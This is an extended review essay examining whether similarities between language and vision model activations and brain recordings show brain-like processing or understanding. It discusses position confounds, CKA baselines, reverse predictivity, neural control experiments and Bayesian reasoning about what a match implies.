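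AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) defend a role for architecture in *From Language to Cognition*, a study that Schrimpf co-supervised. When they held out whole topics, trained models' raw scores on the passages roughly halved, but untrained models still reached about half the score of trained ones. They attribute the untrained models' performance to the network's ability to combine information from several words. But holding out topics does not rule out a simpler explanation based on sentence position, since a passage's fourth sentence is still fourth whatever the topic. Untrained networks also scored best when they combined words and added fixed numbers to mark each word's position, which fits an explanation based on position at least as well.

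The same problem affects the comparison with protein models. Parra used the experiment with 243 sentences, in which length and position explain the largest share of the match between models and brains. The drop in brain scores after removing the models' position signals may therefore partly reflect lost information about length or position rather than grammar. Parra did rule out another worry, that the match arises merely because a model's activity has so many dimensions, by showing that the match remained with fewer dimensions.

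### How far the correction reaches

Nastase (2025), a neuroscientist who had worked on several of the positive studies, including Goldstein, Zada and colleagues' podcast experiment, gave the most detailed reply. In *Open reviews*, Nastase called a draft of the 2026 paper "unequivocally correct" about the random test sentences but feared that readers would apply the criticism to the whole field. A spot check found that many well-known studies, including Caucheteux and King's and the podcast experiment, had tested their models on continuous stretches of the recordings. Hadidi and colleagues confirmed this more systematically in the published version, finding that only one of 28 studies that used other datasets had chosen its test responses at random.

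Nastase also argued that the three datasets are unusual because they are small and two of them use short, artificial texts. The link between brain scores and next-word prediction disappears in these datasets, but it appears in Caucheteux and King's much larger sample and in recordings of people who each listened to five hours of stories. The published paper accepts this and limits its conclusions to the three datasets. It also corrects a small data leak that Nastase had noticed in the draft, which had used the test data as well as the training data to put all its predictors on a common scale.

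So the link with next-word prediction survives the stricter test, although not on the recordings that made it famous. Whether it also survives a control for position is a separate question. Many studies of natural stories control for word rate and speech sounds, but few control for position. An earlier study found a distinctive signal in the first 100 seconds of stories. A model that marks word positions can predict this signal without understanding the plot.

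A word's position in the story cannot easily explain why the podcast listeners' brain activity reflected GPT-2's wrong predictions. Knowing that a word is the 400th does not help us guess which wrong word GPT-2 will predict there. The finding comes from only a few patients, but it is better evidence of a shared process than a high overall score, because it concerns the content of a particular prediction.

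### Training on scrambled brain data

A more drastic control keeps the brain data but breaks its link to the text. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained small language models to become more similar to fMRI responses to the 627 sentences in the two passage experiments combined. The study measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which, like representational similarity analysis, compares how the model and the brain arrange the same sentences relative to one another. A score of 1 means that the arrangements are identical. Rahbar also trained copies of each model on scrambled responses, on random noise, or on the text alone. The results for the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, were as follows.

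| Training target | Similarity to the real brain data | Score on a grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.10 | 74.1% |
| Real brain responses | 0.34 | 74.5% |
| Responses shuffled among the sentences | 0.31 | 74.2% |
| Random noise | 0.31 | 73.6% |

Scrambled responses produced nearly the same gain as the real data, which added only 0.03 in this model and 0.06 to 0.07 in two larger ones. That addition was statistically reliable, so the models learned something specific to the brain, but not much. Because the ceiling was about 0.54, someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude that training had taken the model more than 60% of the way to a perfect match.

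Part of the explanation is that CKA can be well above zero for unrelated data. Rahbar had compressed the brain responses to *k* = 128 numbers for each of *n* = 627 sentences. Each of the 128 columns of numbers can be pictured as a direction in a space with 627 dimensions, one per sentence. Shuffling the sentences produces another 128 directions, unrelated to the first. But two sets of 128 directions in a space of 627 dimensions have to overlap somewhat, and on average they overlap by about

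*k*/*n* = 128/627 ≈ 0.20

The measured CKA between the real and the shuffled responses was 0.204. With 32, 64 and 256 numbers per sentence, it was 0.051, 0.102 and 0.409, again within 1% of *k*/*n*. If *k* equaled *n*, both sets of directions would fill the whole space and overlap completely, even if the data were unrelated.

This baseline applies to two sets of brain data compressed in the same way. Models can score below it, as the model trained only on text did with 0.10, so the baseline can't be subtracted from 0.34 and doesn't fully explain why training on noise raises the score. One possibility is that an ordinary model's activity varies mostly along a few directions, and that training it towards any 128-dimensional target spreads the activity out.

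Rahbar is a single independent researcher who used one dataset and scored the models on the same sentences they had trained on. But the *k*/*n* baseline is easy for others to check, and AlKhamissi and colleagues had already rejected CKA for a similar reason. When they gave trained models random strings of tokens instead of the sentences people had read, CKA hardly changed, and it even gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. Scores from encoding models fell sharply for the random strings. The scrambled-data experiment is therefore a serious reason to doubt CKA, but it does not show that brain scores from regression are equally uninformative.

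Rahbar's grammar test showed no significant benefit from training on brain data. Merlin and Toneva did find a benefit, but they tested whether a classifier could read linguistic properties from a model's activity, while Rahbar tested whether the model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Training on brain data could make information easier to extract without changing what the model does with it. Toneva (2026, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*) accepts that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but argues that researchers can learn about the brain by altering them, as biologists do with laboratory animals. For that purpose, comparing a model with its shuffled control matters more than the score it achieves.

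### Four tests at once

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) argues that prediction should be only the first of four tests. First, a model must predict brain recordings better than simple variables do and better than the best of several distorted controls, such as its own activity shifted in time. Second, its relationships to the recording sites must resemble the sites' relationships with one another. Third, removing a feature, such as how surprising each word is, must harm predictions of the matching brain signal more than predictions of other signals. Fourth, the model's score must be reasonably high compared with the agreement between one brain recording and another.

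Jia applied these tests to six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and to three collections of ECoG, MEG and similar recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four tests. To check the tests themselves, Jia also applied some of them to cases that should pass. A simulated signal passed all four. A brain recording used in place of the model passed the second test in one collection but not in another.

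The result is weaker than it sounds. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test had a positive raw correlation, so the models usually failed to predict the recordings even before Jia introduced any controls. Other researchers have repeatedly found that language models can predict such recordings, so the failure may come from these models or from how Jia prepared the data. No real brain signal of the kind an LLM should predict passed the first test either, which leaves it unclear whether the procedure could have detected one. The four failures are not independent, because a comparison that failed the first test could not pass the third. Jia also required a model to beat the best of eight noisy controls, which is harder than beating a typical one, especially as some of the controls keep much of the original linguistic information. Jia acknowledges that the method is conservative and says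 the result is not a verdict on language models in general.

It is reasonable to ask for more than accurate prediction of brain recordings, but researchers have not agreed on what a successful match between a model and the brain would look like. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) attributes this to limited knowledge of the brain. In vision, neuroscientists already had a rough order of processing stages to compare with a network's layers. They know much less about the stages of language processing, so they have no established way to tell a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

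### Who did what to whom

Ordinary texts make it hard to separate sentence structure from vocabulary, because sentences with different meanings usually contain different words. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, avoided this by writing 108 sentences in six groups, each with a largely shared vocabulary. One group began with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants kept the roles and added detail, so that the cameraman "begrudgingly" brought "awkward" equipment up from the basement. Others swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". A system that relies mainly on words rather than structure will treat the swapped pair as close in meaning.

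Thirty people read each sentence in a powerful fMRI scanner, most of them four times. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the brain responses with four kinds of model:

- an average of fixed word representations, which ignores word order
- five transformer models, whose results they averaged
- a graph that explicitly records the relations between the words
- a hybrid that stores the words separately by role, such as the doer of the action and the thing acted on

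Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with activity in the brain's language areas, and the transformers did no better than an average of word representations, which ignores word order. Most of these pairs have quite different words, so any model can tell them apart. The 918 pairs within the six groups were therefore the more important test. On those pairs, the average had a correlation of −0.20, the transformers −0.05, the graph 0.05 and the hybrid 0.07. A negative correlation means that pairs with more similar representations in the model tended to produce less similar brain responses. The transformers' representations reflected sentence structure better than the average did, but still too weakly to match the brain.

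The models may still have been able to work out who did what. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences in each pair were, its ratings of the difficult pairs correlated at 0.84 with those of a separate group of people, higher than any other method. The hybrid also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the contrast. In four language models, the similarity between the overall representations of two sentences did not reflect whether the same person was doing the action. But some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked the roles reliably. A model can therefore hold this information in a few components while its overall activity mostly reflects the vocabulary.

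Fodor and colleagues conclude that "human-like linguistic behaviour does not entail human-like linguistic representations". They had registered the order of three of the four models in advance, which makes a chance pattern less likely. However, people's ratings of the difficult pairs had almost no correlation with the brain responses. This may be partly because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. But if the brain measure does not agree with people's judgments of meaning, a model's failure to match it is uncertain evidence about meaning. The positive correlations were also small, and the graph model's was highest in the visual cortex, which suggests it partly reflected what the sentences looked like.

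The study supports only the claim that, when vocabulary is controlled for, the overall activity of the transformers tested poorly matches the brain's response to sentence structure. Encoding models might find a closer match, because regression can give more weight to the few units that encode roles in the sentence.

### More training and larger models

If LLMs came to process language more like people as they improved, their brain scores should keep rising. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They compared eight model sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points in training, using five sets of brain recordings. To keep the comparison fair, they took 128 units from every model, since larger models would otherwise give the regression more inputs.

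Brain scores rose steeply at first and peaked after about 8 billion training tokens, then levelled off or declined for the rest of the 300-billion-token training run. Scores on grammar tests followed a similar course, but scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept rising long after brain scores had stopped improving. Brain scores were strongly linked to next-word prediction only up to about 2 billion tokens. Beyond roughly that point, the models' predictions also became a poorer guide to how long people spend reading each word, perhaps because the models had become better than people at predicting text.

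The finding agrees with Caucheteux and King's, in which the best predictors had lower fMRI scores than slightly worse ones. It appears to conflict with a 2024 study by Hong, Wang and colleagues, which found that models with billions of parameters match the brain better than models with millions. Nastase lists that study among those with sound test data. The number of units may explain part of the difference. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) suggests that size matters only up to a point. Models with 3 billion parameters matched the brain as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion did clearly worse. None of the models tested in these studies were close to the size of today's leading models.

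AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language areas mainly handle the rules of language, and that knowledge and reasoning depend on other regions. Independent evidence supports this separation: people with damage confined to the language areas can lose language but still do mathematics. A levelling-off in these areas is therefore only weak evidence of whether a model's reasoning resembles a person's, and testing that would require recordings from the regions people use to reason.

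The link between brain scores and grammar is less secure. Grammatical ability and brain scores both rise early and then flatten, so they would correlate even if neither depended on the other. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* separated them by compressing trained models. Compression damaged the models' handling of grammar, word forms and longer texts, but their brain scores often stayed the same. A model can also gain knowledge without its brain score rising.

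## Brain recordings and vision models

Researchers can compare networks with brains more strictly in vision than in language. Monkeys are good at recognising objects, so neuroscientists can study this ability by placing electrodes in the relevant part of a monkey's brain and recording single neurons or small clusters. An fMRI voxel, by contrast, combines the activity of a vast number of neurons. Researchers can also show the same picture dozens of times and average away much of the noise, and they can control what each picture contains. Because "What object is this?" has a correct answer, it is easy to tell whether a monkey, a person or a network has done the task.

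Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, used all of these advantages. They took seven categories of object, such as cars, fruits and animals, with seven three-dimensional computer models in each. They made 40 pictures of every model at random sizes, positions and angles, for a total of 1,960. Each picture had a different, randomly chosen background, so a network could not recognise a plane by the sky around it. Two macaques saw each picture about 47 times, for a tenth of a second at a time. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects.

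The researchers then tested how well a classifier could identify the category from the activity at these sites and from an equal number of network units with a similar amount of noise. The best networks of the time matched the IT cortex, while older models inspired by the visual system did far worse. The networks also predicted the responses of individual sites better than the older models did. Cadieu and colleagues said only that poor performance no longer ruled out the possibility that networks recognise objects by the same mechanisms as brains.

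### From the 2014 findings to Brain-Score

More surprisingly, Daniel Yamins and colleagues, working with the same group at about the same time, found that a network trained only to classify objects matched IT neurons better than one trained directly to predict the neurons' responses (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*). This suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped the IT cortex. Networks that learn from unlabelled pictures later also matched IT neurons well, which weakened that inference.

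Brain-Score, an online leaderboard, made such comparisons routine. Anyone can submit a network, and the organisers test it on private data from dozens of experiments on brains and behaviour. To score a network against the IT cortex, they compress each layer's activity, use regression to predict the recordings from it, and report the result for the best layer.

### More accurate networks, poorer predictions

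For several years, the networks that recognised objects best also tended to predict recordings from the IT cortex best. Linsley and colleagues found on three benchmarks that this is no longer true. On Brain-Score, more accurate networks predicted the IT recordings better until accuracy reached about 70% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks at that level explained about half of the variance in the recordings, and more accurate ones have explained less.

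Linsley and colleagues then tested hundreds of networks from a public library on newer recordings from monkeys that had looked at different parts of natural images. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched the IT cortex no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

The third benchmark compares the parts of a picture that matter to people with those that matter to networks. In an online game, people taught a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the most informative parts of each picture. The researchers compared these highlights with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A network trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input matched best, capturing about half of the variance in the human highlights. More accurate networks matched less well because they had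 begun to use other features, such as background textures. This benchmark is less direct than the neural ones, since people may misjudge which parts they rely on, but it shows the same reversal.

The brain scores of language models also levelled off while their reasoning improved, probably because the brain's language areas are not where reasoning happens. A similar explanation works less well for vision, since the IT cortex seems to be for recognising objects. Even so, some of the latest gains in accuracy may come from skills that monkeys don't need, such as telling similar dog breeds apart.

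Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data predicted neurons better, but neither size, design nor training data explained why some of the more accurate networks predicted neurons better than others. Linsley and colleagues infer that the more accurate networks have found visual strategies that primates do not use. But networks that the researchers trained to rely on the parts of pictures that people had highlighted matched the IT cortex significantly better.

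### Predicting the network from the brain

All these neural scores measure how well a network predicts a brain, so a network can contain a great deal that the brain does not without lowering its score. Suppose 200 of a network's 1,000 units carry the information that IT neurons carry, and the other 800 respond to things those neurons do not respond to. The regression can give those 800 units weights near zero, and the network will still score well.

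Muzellec and Kar (2025) therefore added a test in the opposite direction in *Reverse Predictivity*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. The usual test, which Muzellec and Kar call forward predictivity, uses a network's units to predict the response at each site in the IT cortex. Reverse predictivity uses the responses at those sites to predict the activity of each unit. The study used 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against varied backgrounds, and another 300 images of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other stylised forms (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026).

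Networks with high forward scores explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but they often contained units whose activity could not be predicted from those responses. When Muzellec and Kar compared neurons from two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, call the network units that neurons predict well "common" and the rest "unique". They recorded from 288 sites in two macaques whose task was to distinguish between two kinds of object at a time, across all 45 pairings of ten kinds. Eighty people supplied human data for comparison. The 10% of units that best matched the IT cortex predicted both human and monkey performance better than the worst-matching 10%. The imbalance between how well units predict neurons and how well neurons predict units appeared in four quite different network designs.

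Some changes that raise a network's forward score lower its reverse score. Greater capacity and training for a single task are examples Muzellec gave in a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*. Training a network on several goals that matter for behaviour can improve both scores. Muzellec and Kar also found that the reverse score depends on how well a network withstands misleading changes to its input.

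Some of the imbalance could come from sample size alone. Two monkeys supply similar numbers of recordings, but a network layer can have thousands of units, far more than the experiment has recording sites. A few hundred sites may be too few to predict everything those units do, even if the IT cortex as a whole contains the information. So recordings from a small sample of neurons can't establish that the unpredicted part of a network is "biologically inaccessible", as Muzellec and Kar call it.

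A follow-up suggests that numbers are not the whole explanation. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained versions of one network with the same units and tested them on the same IT recordings. They changed only how the network's activity was spread out. If we rank the directions in which the activity varies from strongest to weakest, the share of variance along the *i*-th direction falls off roughly as

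λᵢ ∝ *i*^(−α)

A larger α means that more of the variation lies along a few directions. As α increased, the reverse score rose from 12% to 29%. Forward scores fell, so the researchers combined the forward score *F* and the reverse score *R* into a single measure that is low if either one is low:

2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

This measure rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in forward prediction as modest, but their rounded figures imply that *F* fell from roughly half or more to about a third. The best reverse scores also came from networks with an α between 1.2 and 1.6, although earlier research found a value of about 1 in the visual cortex. A network can therefore become easier to predict from neurons because its activity is simpler, without becoming more like a brain in other ways.

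Kar and Muzellec, who conducted the original study, describe its lesson differently. According to York University, Kar thinks networks that fail the reverse test are not good hypotheses about the brain, whereas Muzellec, in a talk, presents networks as the strongest available hypotheses about how the brain works. These views are compatible, because the best available hypothesis can still be a poor one.

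### Equal predictions from different networks

Comparing a network with a brain requires deciding how much freedom to allow in matching the two. The strictest method would pair each unit with a single neuron, while regression can match a neuron with any mixture of units. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) bases its standard on the kind of mapping that relates one animal's neurons to another's. If a kind of mapping fails between two monkeys, it is too strict for testing networks.

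Regression can be too lenient a test, because a network can predict the responses of the brain's face region without having anything that works like it. The human brain has regions that respond especially strongly to faces, bodies or places, and networks have units that prefer the same categories. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* (2026) reports that these units lack the stable response patterns of the corresponding human regions, though the networks could still predict the regions' responses. The researchers ran the regression without any of the category-selective units, and separately with only those units, and concluded that they were neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction.

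A more demanding test is to use a network to control a neuron. Researchers choose a firing rate, have the network generate a picture that should produce it, and show the picture to a monkey. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes series of pictures designed to move a neuron through 11 firing rates, some far outside its normal range. Leading networks that had predicted neurons' responses about equally well differed in how well their pictures controlled those responses. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, had already found this with two versions of ResNet-50, only one of which had been trained to withstand misleading changes to images. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation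 between Brain Prediction and Control*, also report that strong prediction does not guarantee control.

The difference makes sense because features tend to occur together in natural pictures. If a neuron responds to fur and a network responds to pointed ears, both will respond to photographs of cats. Only the network will respond to a generated picture with pointed ears but no fur. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether large models that predict brain responses will help to explain how brains work. Control experiments can help answer this question because they can expose false explanations that ordinary prediction does not rule out.

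### What 162 networks have in common

The evidence so far has mostly concerned what networks contain that brains apparently do not. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for what networks have in common, then tested whether brains share it.

The researchers showed 162 networks 22,248 pictures, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they calculated how similarly it represented every pair of pictures, and reduced these similarities to 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every picture a score for how strongly it belongs to some group, so pictures of food might score high on one dimension and pictures of red things on another. They then matched each network's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other network. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161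 networks, adjusted so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. By comparison, separate runs of the analysis on a single network typically agreed at 0.84. Most networks had some widely shared dimensions and some that were largely their own. When people looked at the pictures with the highest values on a dimension, they found no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions, but only 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions usually grouped pictures by the kind of object they showed.

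Networks with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the IT cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). Mahner and colleagues then divided each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a more specific half. The universal half predicted neurons significantly better. It also predicted 42% of people's choices, compared with 37% for the specific half and 33% for guessing, a small but reliable advantage.

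This strengthens Muzellec and Kar's case that only part of a network resembles the brain. Muzellec and Kar used neurons to identify the common units, whereas Mahner and colleagues identified the universal dimensions by comparing networks with one another, and only afterwards compared those dimensions with brains. The specific dimensions contribute as much as the universal ones to a network's overall pattern of similarities.

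Mahner and colleagues suggest that networks and brains converge because the same visual world shapes both. Their comparisons give this some support, since none of a network's size, design or accuracy on ImageNet accounted for how universal its dimensions were. But people built these networks for tasks they find useful, and the pictures show everyday objects, so some of the agreement may reflect human choices about what to photograph and what to recognise. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may not represent all possible ways of seeing, and that the convergence is far from complete.

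### Similar content, different process

The strongest evidence from vision research is that some networks and primate brains represent many of the same properties, especially what kind of object a picture shows. But two systems can represent the same property and compute it differently, so comparing the processes requires evidence about the order and timing of the steps, or about how each system learned them.

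*Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with the IT cortex of macaques that either just looked at pictures or actively identified the objects in them. The networks predicted the neurons' responses less well during the active task, although the researchers had expected the opposite because the networks had learned to recognise objects. The drop was much larger for responses 170–200 milliseconds after the picture appeared than for those at 70–100 milliseconds. By the later period, signals have had time to pass back and forth between neurons, which doesn't happen in many vision networks. Responses during the active task also predicted which pictures the monkeys found difficult better than responses during passive viewing did, so the processing that the networks miss seems to matter for recognition.

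A study from Meta compares how brains and neural networks learn. Networks learn by backpropagation. After a network processes a picture, the training procedure measures the error at the output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each connection contributed to it. The procedure uses these results, called gradients, to adjust the connections. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain does anything equivalent.

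Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, made three predictions about what they would see if the brain uses backpropagation. A network's gradients should help to predict brain activity. They should predict it later than the network's ordinary activity does, because the error is known only at the end of processing, and they should match higher visual areas before lower ones. The researchers tested this mainly with DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabelled pictures, using fMRI recordings of eight people who each saw about 10,000 scenes and MEG recordings of four people who saw 22,500 pictures.

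The network's ordinary activity followed the brain's hierarchy. Its early layers best predicted the first visual areas, its later layers best predicted areas further along, and the later layers' predictions also peaked later. Across brain regions, the correlation between distance from the first visual area and the depth of the best layer was 0.35. For the gradients it was −0.27, so the order was, if anything, reversed. The gradients of all the layers also matched brain activity best at the same moment. Yet in this network and seven others, the gradients predicted some brain activity that ordinary activity could not. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and networks probably learn similar representations by fundamentally different mechanisms.

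The evidence against backpropagation in the brain is suggestive but not decisive. Both correlations are modest, and neither fMRI nor MEG can detect learning signals at individual connections. Adults may also have had little to learn from photographs of mostly familiar things. For some of the other seven networks, the researchers calculated gradients from how well a picture matched a caption, although those networks had originally been trained for other goals.

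Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns how each system came to recognise objects, not how it recognises them now. Two pupils can add in the same way even if one learned to carry the 1 from a teacher and the other worked it out from examples. The late responses in the IT cortex arise while the monkey is doing the task, so they are more direct evidence that networks and primates recognise objects differently.

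## What a match or mismatch with the brain implies about understanding

Even a perfect brain score would not settle whether an LLM understands what it reads. Getting from similar activity to understanding takes an argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. People understand language.
2. Certain processes in their brains produce this understanding.
3. An LLM processes language in a similar way.
4. The LLM therefore probably understands language too, and similarity to the brain is a fair standard by which to judge it.

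Hardly anyone disputes that people understand language, but people don't understand everything they read. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "More people have been to Russia than I have", which can seem fine until the reader tries to work out what it means. A recording of someone reading therefore doesn't always capture understanding. The other two premises are less secure, because they depend on which brain processes matter and on what counts as similar.

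### From prediction to process

Recording studies show that a model's activity predicts brain activity, whereas the argument requires the model and the brain to work in similar ways. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, use formal logic to examine this step. Let P stand for "the model correlates with human brain or behavioural data" and Q for "the model does what humans do". Researchers often seem to reason as follows:

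If P, then Q. P. Therefore Q.

The argument is valid in form, but it assumes that if a model correlates with human data, it does what people do. Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes this about something as complex as the brain. They think the defensible claim is the reverse, that a model which does what people do should correlate with human data. But under that claim, a correlation does not prove that the model does what people do. Concluding that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained.

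Guest and Martin make the same point with their version of the clock comparison. A clockwork clock needs winding, but that does not mean a digital clock does too. They add that researchers count a match as evidence of similarity but do not count a mismatch as evidence against it. When a network mistakes a subtly altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon, researchers tend to conclude that the network needs better training, not that it was never human-like. If so, they are not really testing the claim that it is human-like.

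*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticizes the same inference in claims about Centaur, an LLM that Binz, Akata and colleagues trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. They reported that this training made Centaur's internal activity more like human brain activity. *Taming the Centaur(s)* argues that neither this result nor Centaur's success at predicting people's choices shows that Centaur makes choices the way people do.

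Inferring understanding from a match with brain recordings is not logically valid, but the recordings can still be evidence. A doctor who infers pneumonia from a cough, a fever and a shadow on an X-ray also reasons from effects to a cause. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. Such an inference can be reasonable if someone has compared the rival explanations. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a match is if the model understands than if it does not.

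### How much a match should change our minds

Bayes' theorem gives the answer. Let U mean that the model understands language and M that it matches the brain. Then

P(U | M) = P(M | U) · P(U) / [P(M | U) · P(U) + P(M | not U) · P(not U)]

Here P(U) is the probability of understanding before we learn of the match, and P(U | M) is the probability afterwards. Suppose we begin undecided, at 0.5, and think that a model that understands has a 0.9 chance of matching. If a model without understanding would match with a probability of 0.8, the result is

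0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The match has barely changed the probability that the model understands. If a model without understanding had only a 0.2 probability of matching, the result would be 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82. The numbers are invented, but they show that a match is strong evidence of understanding only if a model without understanding would be unlikely to match, even when a model that understands would be likely to.

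For an ordinary brain score, the less favourable calculation is probably more accurate. Networks with random connections reach about half the score of trained ones on some recordings, and sentence length and position explain much of the match in others. Two quantities that drift slowly over time also often correlate by accident. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary paper by Meijer in which the activity of mouse neurons correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

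More specific matches are better evidence. A system that couldn't use context would be unlikely to make the same wrong guess about the next word that GPT-2 and podcast listeners made. But understanding a story takes much more than predicting words in context.

Repeating a weak test adds only limited evidence. In the case that gave 0.53, a match is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely with understanding as without it. Ten independent matches would multiply the odds by 1.125¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 and raise the probability to about 0.76. But if sentence position influences the score in all ten studies, the matches are not independent, and the tenth adds almost no evidence.

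### Which part of the brain matches

The brain recordings that LLMs predict best come from a network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that specialises in language. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, argue that much of what we call understanding happens outside this network. They distinguish formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "a beautiful five days in New York" is acceptable but "a days" is not. Functional competence also draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world and a sense of what other people are thinking.

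In brain scans, the language network responds to sentences but not to arithmetic, logic or computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess, reason about causes and handle complicated social situations. Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. Their description of LLMs' functional competence as patchy is out of date, but the warning also applies to brain scores, because a model can resemble the language network without resembling the parts of the brain that reason.

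Casto and colleagues argue that the brain's language network provides only shallow understanding. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog, which suggests that it does not check sentences against knowledge of the world. They write that "it only knows how people talk about" things. They propose that deep understanding requires the network to export information to other regions, which build models of the minds, objects and places that the words describe.

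The best evidence for export comes from studies of how people think about other people's minds. The right temporo-parietal junction responds when people read about a character's beliefs, even if they aren't asked about the story. It also responds to silent films that require thinking about mental states, so it is not specific to language. There is less evidence of export for objects and places, and some studies have found no export at all. Casto and colleagues also accept that activity in these regions may be necessary for deep understanding without being sufficient, since a reader can try to picture a scene from a muddled description and fail. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the depth of someone's understanding from behaviour, which makes the proposal difficult to refute.

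If Casto and colleagues are right, similarity to the brain supports a much weaker conclusion than the one usually drawn from it. They give GPT-2, the model used in several of the best-known matches, as a clear example of a system that processes language only shallowly. On their view, a perfect match between GPT-2 and the brain's language network would be evidence that GPT-2 understands language shallowly.

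Changes during training also link the match to formal competence. As language models improve, they come to predict activity in the left hemisphere better than in the right. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that this difference emerges along with the ability to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, but not with performance on any of four tests of functional competence. The pattern held in two other languages.

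Some evidence points the other way. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked beyond the language network for areas that respond to a concept however it appears. They used recordings of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, such as "bird", in sentences, in clouds of related words and in pictures. For each voxel, they calculated

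C = ⅓ [*r*(S, P) + *r*(S, W) + *r*(W, P)]

where S, P and W are the voxel's average responses to the 180 concepts as sentences, pictures and word clouds, and *r* is the correlation between two such sets of responses. C is high if the concepts that produce a strong response in one format also do so in the others. The 15 models they tested, some of which had learned only from text, predicted activity better where C was higher, even in areas that responded only weakly to language.

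This makes it harder to say that LLMs match only the machinery of language. But the name of the concept appeared beside every picture, so the participants read a word in all three formats. Responding consistently to the concept of a bird is also much simpler than the kind of understanding that Casto and colleagues call deep, such as following a story about a bird.

Another objection is that the separation between language and thought in adults may mislead us about how thought develops. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) points out that two abilities can use different mechanisms in an adult brain even if they did not develop separately. Someone who develops aphasia at sixty has had decades to learn through language. This weakens the claim that thought develops without any help from language, but not the claim that adult reasoning requires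 more than the brain's language areas.

An LLM need not separate language from reasoning as the brain does, either. It might use many of the same units for grammar and for reasoning, and a comparison with the brain's language network would then capture only part of what those units do. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) investigates this question by looking inside the models.

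### Why models and brains might be alike

Even a genuine match in the right brain regions could have a cause other than similar processing. The simplest is that LLMs learn from text that people wrote. If people think of robins as more typical birds than penguins, their sentences will reflect it, and a network can learn the pattern without sorting birds as people do. The match would then be evidence about how the people who wrote the training data think. But people also learn many of their concepts from what others say, so learning a pattern this way doesn't necessarily mean understanding it poorly.

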